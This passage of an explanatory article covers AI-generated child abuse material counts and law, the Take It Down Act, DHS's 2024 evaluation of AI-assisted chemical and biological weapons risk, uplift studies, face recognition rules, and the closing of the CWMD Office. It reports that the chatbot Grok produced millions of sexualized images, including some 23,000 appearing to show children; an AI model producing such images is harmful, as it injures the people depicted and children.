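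Later counts did show very rapid growth. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives reports from American technology companies, logged about 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, still well under 1% of all the reports it received that year. The Internet Watch Foundation found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, as video tools improved.

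The American center's total for 2025 passed one million, but Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had found abuse material in data it had collected to train AI models. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much new material offenders were making. The British video count is smaller but much closer to what Mayorkas was describing.

The law is also less settled than his phrase might suggest. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated images that only appeared to show real children, partly because making them harmed no actual child. Prosecutors can still use obscenity law against such images, and the ruling did not protect altered pictures of identifiable children. In 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man accused of possessing obscene AI-generated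 images at home, citing an older ruling on private possession. The man still faced charges of making the images and sending them to a minor, and the government appealed the dismissal.

The objection behind the 2002 ruling has weakened, because image generators may have been trained on photographs of real abuse and convincing fakes now interfere with the search for real victims. But a judge has to decide whether those harms justify punishing someone for an image of a person who does not exist, and Congress had not settled the question when Mayorkas testified.

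Congress did act on deepfakes of real people. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The need for speed became clear before that requirement took effect. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days around the start of 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. These totals are approximate because the group extrapolated from a sample. By then, anyone with an account on a major social network could make the kind of image Mayorkas had warned about.

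## Biological and chemical weapons, and what Mayorkas asked of Congress

In autumn 2023, Mayorkas tied only one of his AI warnings to a specific request. He asked Congress to keep the CWMD Office open, partly so it could address the danger of someone using AI to make a biological weapon. The office's legal authority was due to expire on 21 December 2023.

The AI work was new. On 30 October, the day before the Senate hearing, President Biden signed an executive order that gave the secretary of homeland security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and how AI might help to counter them. The executive order also covered synthetic nucleic acids, which are DNA and RNA that companies make for customers. Scientists buy them for ordinary research, but a few sequences could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Biden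 told the White House science office to write standards for screening customers and their orders, and told agencies that fund biological research to make their grantees buy from companies that followed the standards.

### The case for renewing the office

In his written testimony, Mayorkas argued that Congress should renew the CWMD Office's legal authority "without delay", because the order had given the office a part in evaluating and reducing this risk and it could not do the work without that authority. He named no group that was trying to use AI in this way. He wrote that terrorists remained interested in weapons of mass destruction, although American counterterrorism had reduced their ability to carry out large attacks.

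In his opening statement to the Senate, Mayorkas listed the office among four authorities that had expired or were about to, along with chemical plant inspections, defenses against drones and a foreign surveillance law. He said a lapse would make it harder to detect biological and nuclear threats and to guard against AI-assisted biological weapons, "as President Biden charged us with doing yesterday", according to Rev.

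The department was already campaigning to renew the office before Biden signed the order, so AI was an added reason. Government Executive's *Biden administration pleads for WMD office's salvation* (2023) reported the case that Mary Ellen Callahan, the office's head, and her colleagues made earlier that October. They pointed to 56,000 personal radiation detectors in the field, 400 air samplers used to monitor for biological attacks, training for local police, and protection for events such as the Super Bowl. Their reported case did not include AI. Both homeland security committees had already approved renewal bills, but the immediate obstacle was that the House had no speaker and could not pass anything.

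Mayorkas warned that more than $130 million a year in grants to state and local responders would stop. Members of Congress could easily see how that would affect police and fire departments at home, whereas the AI evaluation was one day old and had produced nothing.

His claim that DHS could not do the AI work without the office was also too strong. Biden had assigned the evaluation to the secretary, and DHS was already planning to move the office's staff and their expertise elsewhere in the department if the office's authority lapsed. But Callahan expected this to be DHS's largest reassignment of its kind ever, and it would have come in the middle of an evaluation due in late April.

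### Senator Peters's question

The Senate committee discussed AI and biology once, in the last minutes of the hearing, when Peters, the chairman, raised the subject with Christine Abizaid of the National Counterterrorism Center rather than with Mayorkas. Rev's *Senate Homeland Security Committee Hearing Part 2 Transcript* (2023) records him saying that biology combined with technologies such as AI offered "all sorts of opportunities to create bioweapons". He then asked about the threat from poorly run laboratories abroad, a slightly different issue.

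Abizaid replied that most of what her center was seeing was too sophisticated for the terrorists it followed to "immediately leverage". She said AI could increase their capability over time, and she expected the next generation of models to be a concern. She thought regulation, or protections on the models themselves, would be important for keeping the most dangerous information from people who meant harm. She also said the government's biosecurity center was trying to extend its monitoring from the most advanced laboratories to less sophisticated ones.

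Abizaid's answer was more useful to Congress than anything Mayorkas had said on the subject, because she separated what terrorists could do in 2023 from what later models might allow. She covered only the groups her center followed, not governments that employ weapons scientists or a trained biologist acting alone. Peters closed the hearing immediately afterward, so nobody asked what kind of model would change her mind.

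About half an hour earlier, Rand Paul had called the creation of more dangerous viruses "as dangerous as nuclear weapons". He was worried about research laboratories and did not mention AI. Both of the committee's leaders feared engineered diseases, but Peters wanted to renew the CWMD Office, while Paul wanted limits on risky research and the release of government records on the origins of COVID-19.

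### The report of June 2024

The CWMD Office finished its evaluation in April 2024, and DHS made it public in June. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes the office as writing that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" by helping hostile actors plan and carry out CBRN attacks. The office's "may" is weaker than the "likely" that Mayorkas had used about foreign influence.

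Callahan told Nover in *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat* that her staff had focused on chemical and biological weapons because AI was further along in those fields and some models already contained relevant information. The Department of Energy was preparing a separate, classified report on nuclear and radiological threats, so the public report's limited attention to nuclear weapons does not mean officials thought the risk was low.

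FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* describes the weaknesses the office found. AI companies handled safety in different ways, and some had better access than others to experts on chemical and biological threats. Much basic science can be used for both peaceful and harmful purposes. Existing biological and chemical security rules had known gaps, and no general law governed oversight of AI research.

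The recommendations went well beyond AI companies:

| Who would act | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| AI developers | Let outsiders test models before release, report hazards afterward, and take more care over publishing code and model weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) |
| Keepers of scientific data | Ask for more credentials from users of high-risk databases, and keep the most sensitive data out of public collections on which AI could train |
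| Laboratories and suppliers | Check who customers are, and put an official in charge of the step from digital design to physical material |
| Federal agencies | Define which AI answers are too dangerous, train vetted model testers, and share threat information with states and cities |

MeriTalk adds that the office wanted programs to teach policymakers, scientists and the public about the risks. The office also proposed a "safe harbor" for people who report a danger, including one they created by accident. Callahan thought protecting them from prosecution might require new regulation.

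Callahan told Nover that she had become "more sanguine" after studying AI closely. She said that physically making a weapon was still hard, and that the authorities could stop someone at any of the many steps between an idea and an attack. This is a good argument against equating a chatbot's dangerous answer with a weapon, and it explains why her office had recommendations for laboratories and suppliers.

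Callahan's approach depended heavily on cooperation. She did not ask for new powers at first, and cited Mayorkas's view that regulation can fall behind technology. But voluntary promises bind only the companies that make them. The report also did not focus on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Callahan considered the information inside a model more important than how its developer released it. A model that was never trained on dangerous data is indeed harder to misuse. The release method matters too, because a company can cut off a customer who misuses its hosted model but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

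Early experiments supported a cautious view. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had teams plan hypothetical attacks with or without a chatbot and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Within about a year, AI developers had become less confident. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent that July.

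Laboratory skill remained an obstacle in a trial run in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared 153 novices, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core set of tasks, not a significant difference. The result supports Callahan's point about physical work, but it is weak evidence about current models because those in the trial were more than a year old by late 2026.

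### AI as a tool for the department

The cargo, forced labor and fentanyl work in Mayorkas's written testimony belonged to the department's first AI Task Force, which he had announced in his April 2023 speech. The task force was also supposed to help trace the chemicals traffickers use to make fentanyl and identify important points in criminal networks. Customs officers cannot open every container, so software that ranks shipments by risk could save them a lot of time. But Mayorkas reported no results from the task force. He gave many figures on fentanyl seizures in his testimony but did not attribute any of the seizures to AI.

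In September 2023, the Homeland Security Advisory Council, a panel of outside advisers, delivered a study of AI that Mayorkas had requested. He praised the work but did not describe any of its recommendations.

Besides the work on weapons, infrastructure, cyberspace and intellectual property, Biden's order told DHS to promote AI safety standards abroad and help attract skilled workers. By the following April, DHS had published safety guidelines for infrastructure operators and received thousands of applications from AI specialists (DHS, 2024). The CWMD Office was also using AI to improve its detectors and search for early signs of a biological threat.

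Civil liberties groups objected to much of this because they were concerned about bias and surveillance. In 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face recognition software and found that many programs wrongly matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Better software would not solve the surveillance problem, because a more accurate system is better at tracking people. In September 2024, more than 140 groups wrote to Mayorkas asking him to stop using immigration-related AI tools that did not meet new federal safeguards.

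Mayorkas's main answer was the face recognition rules DHS had issued in September 2023. They required the department to test every use for bias and to review the systems it already had. US citizens could opt out of some uses outside law enforcement, and officers could not take enforcement action based on a face match alone. The department's privacy and civil rights offices would review new uses. These were real limits, but the opt-out excluded noncitizens, whom DHS deals with most in immigration enforcement. The offices reviewing new uses were also part of DHS.

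The rules were also only department policy, so they depended on later secretaries to uphold them. In 2025, immigration officers began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by their faces, and 404 Media reported that people could not refuse a scan. Bennie Thompson said immigration officials had told his committee that they treated a match as "definitive", even against a birth certificate. If that is accurate, that practice is very hard to reconcile with the ban on relying on a match alone.

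### What happened to the office and the order

The House passed a two-year extension of the CWMD Office in December 2023. The bill, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 3224* (2023), reached the Senate nine days before the deadline and went to Peters's committee. The House sponsor, Anthony D'Esposito of New York, had wanted a seven-year extension but settled for two years because of the official cost estimate, according to Federal News Network. The Senate did not act in time. Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS* attributes this to procedural maneuvers by Paul but gives no details.

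Sources differ on the office's legal status after that. Federal News Network reported that its authorization had expired in December, while stopgap funding legislation published by GovInfo moved the termination date to the day after the temporary funding ran out. Either way, Congress kept the office funded without a long-term renewal. Callahan said it lost 24 of its roughly 240 employees between October and February.

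The office's staff had also ranked it 430th of 432 federal offices as a place to work. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024), a review by Congress's audit agency, found progress on earlier management problems but called for more improvement.

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The CWMD Office had already delivered its evaluation, but the revocation removed the assignment that Mayorkas had cited when he asked Congress to save the office. That spring, Callahan, who had left government by then, argued against closing the office in *The US can't afford to dismantle DHS's Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, published in The Hill. She opened with drones spraying chemicals over a stadium and wrote about the coming World Cup and Olympics. She mentioned AI in only one sentence, as something that could "eventually" make weapons easier to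 develop.

The administration proposed dismantling the office, and Congress agreed in the 2026 spending act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026* divides about $375 million among other parts of DHS, with no separate item for AI. Customs took over the large radiation scanners, the science directorate got the research, and the policy office got risk assessment. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) received about $138 million for training, biological detection and a program that helps cities find nuclear material. That is close to the sum Mayorkas had said would disappear, so Congress seems to have kept most of the local support.

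A senior civil servant now coordinates the work instead of an assistant secretary. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, thinks moving the scanners and the training made sense, but expects the subject to have much less influence within the department. He also wants Congress to rewrite the law that still describes the old office.

The Trump administration dropped Biden's order but kept some of the policy on biological risk. In May 2025, Trump ordered new screening standards for synthetic DNA within 90 days, but the White House science office missed the deadline. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and check customers. It also assigned a center in the Commerce Department to test advanced models for biological and other security risks.

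Both ideas resemble what the CWMD Office recommended in 2024, but other agencies lead on both. As of late 2026, DHS has a coordinator and risk assessors in its policy office, but it lacks both the presidential assignment and the dedicated office that Mayorkas described to Congress. The screening proposal also has a large gap because it would not cover private buyers who take no federal research money.
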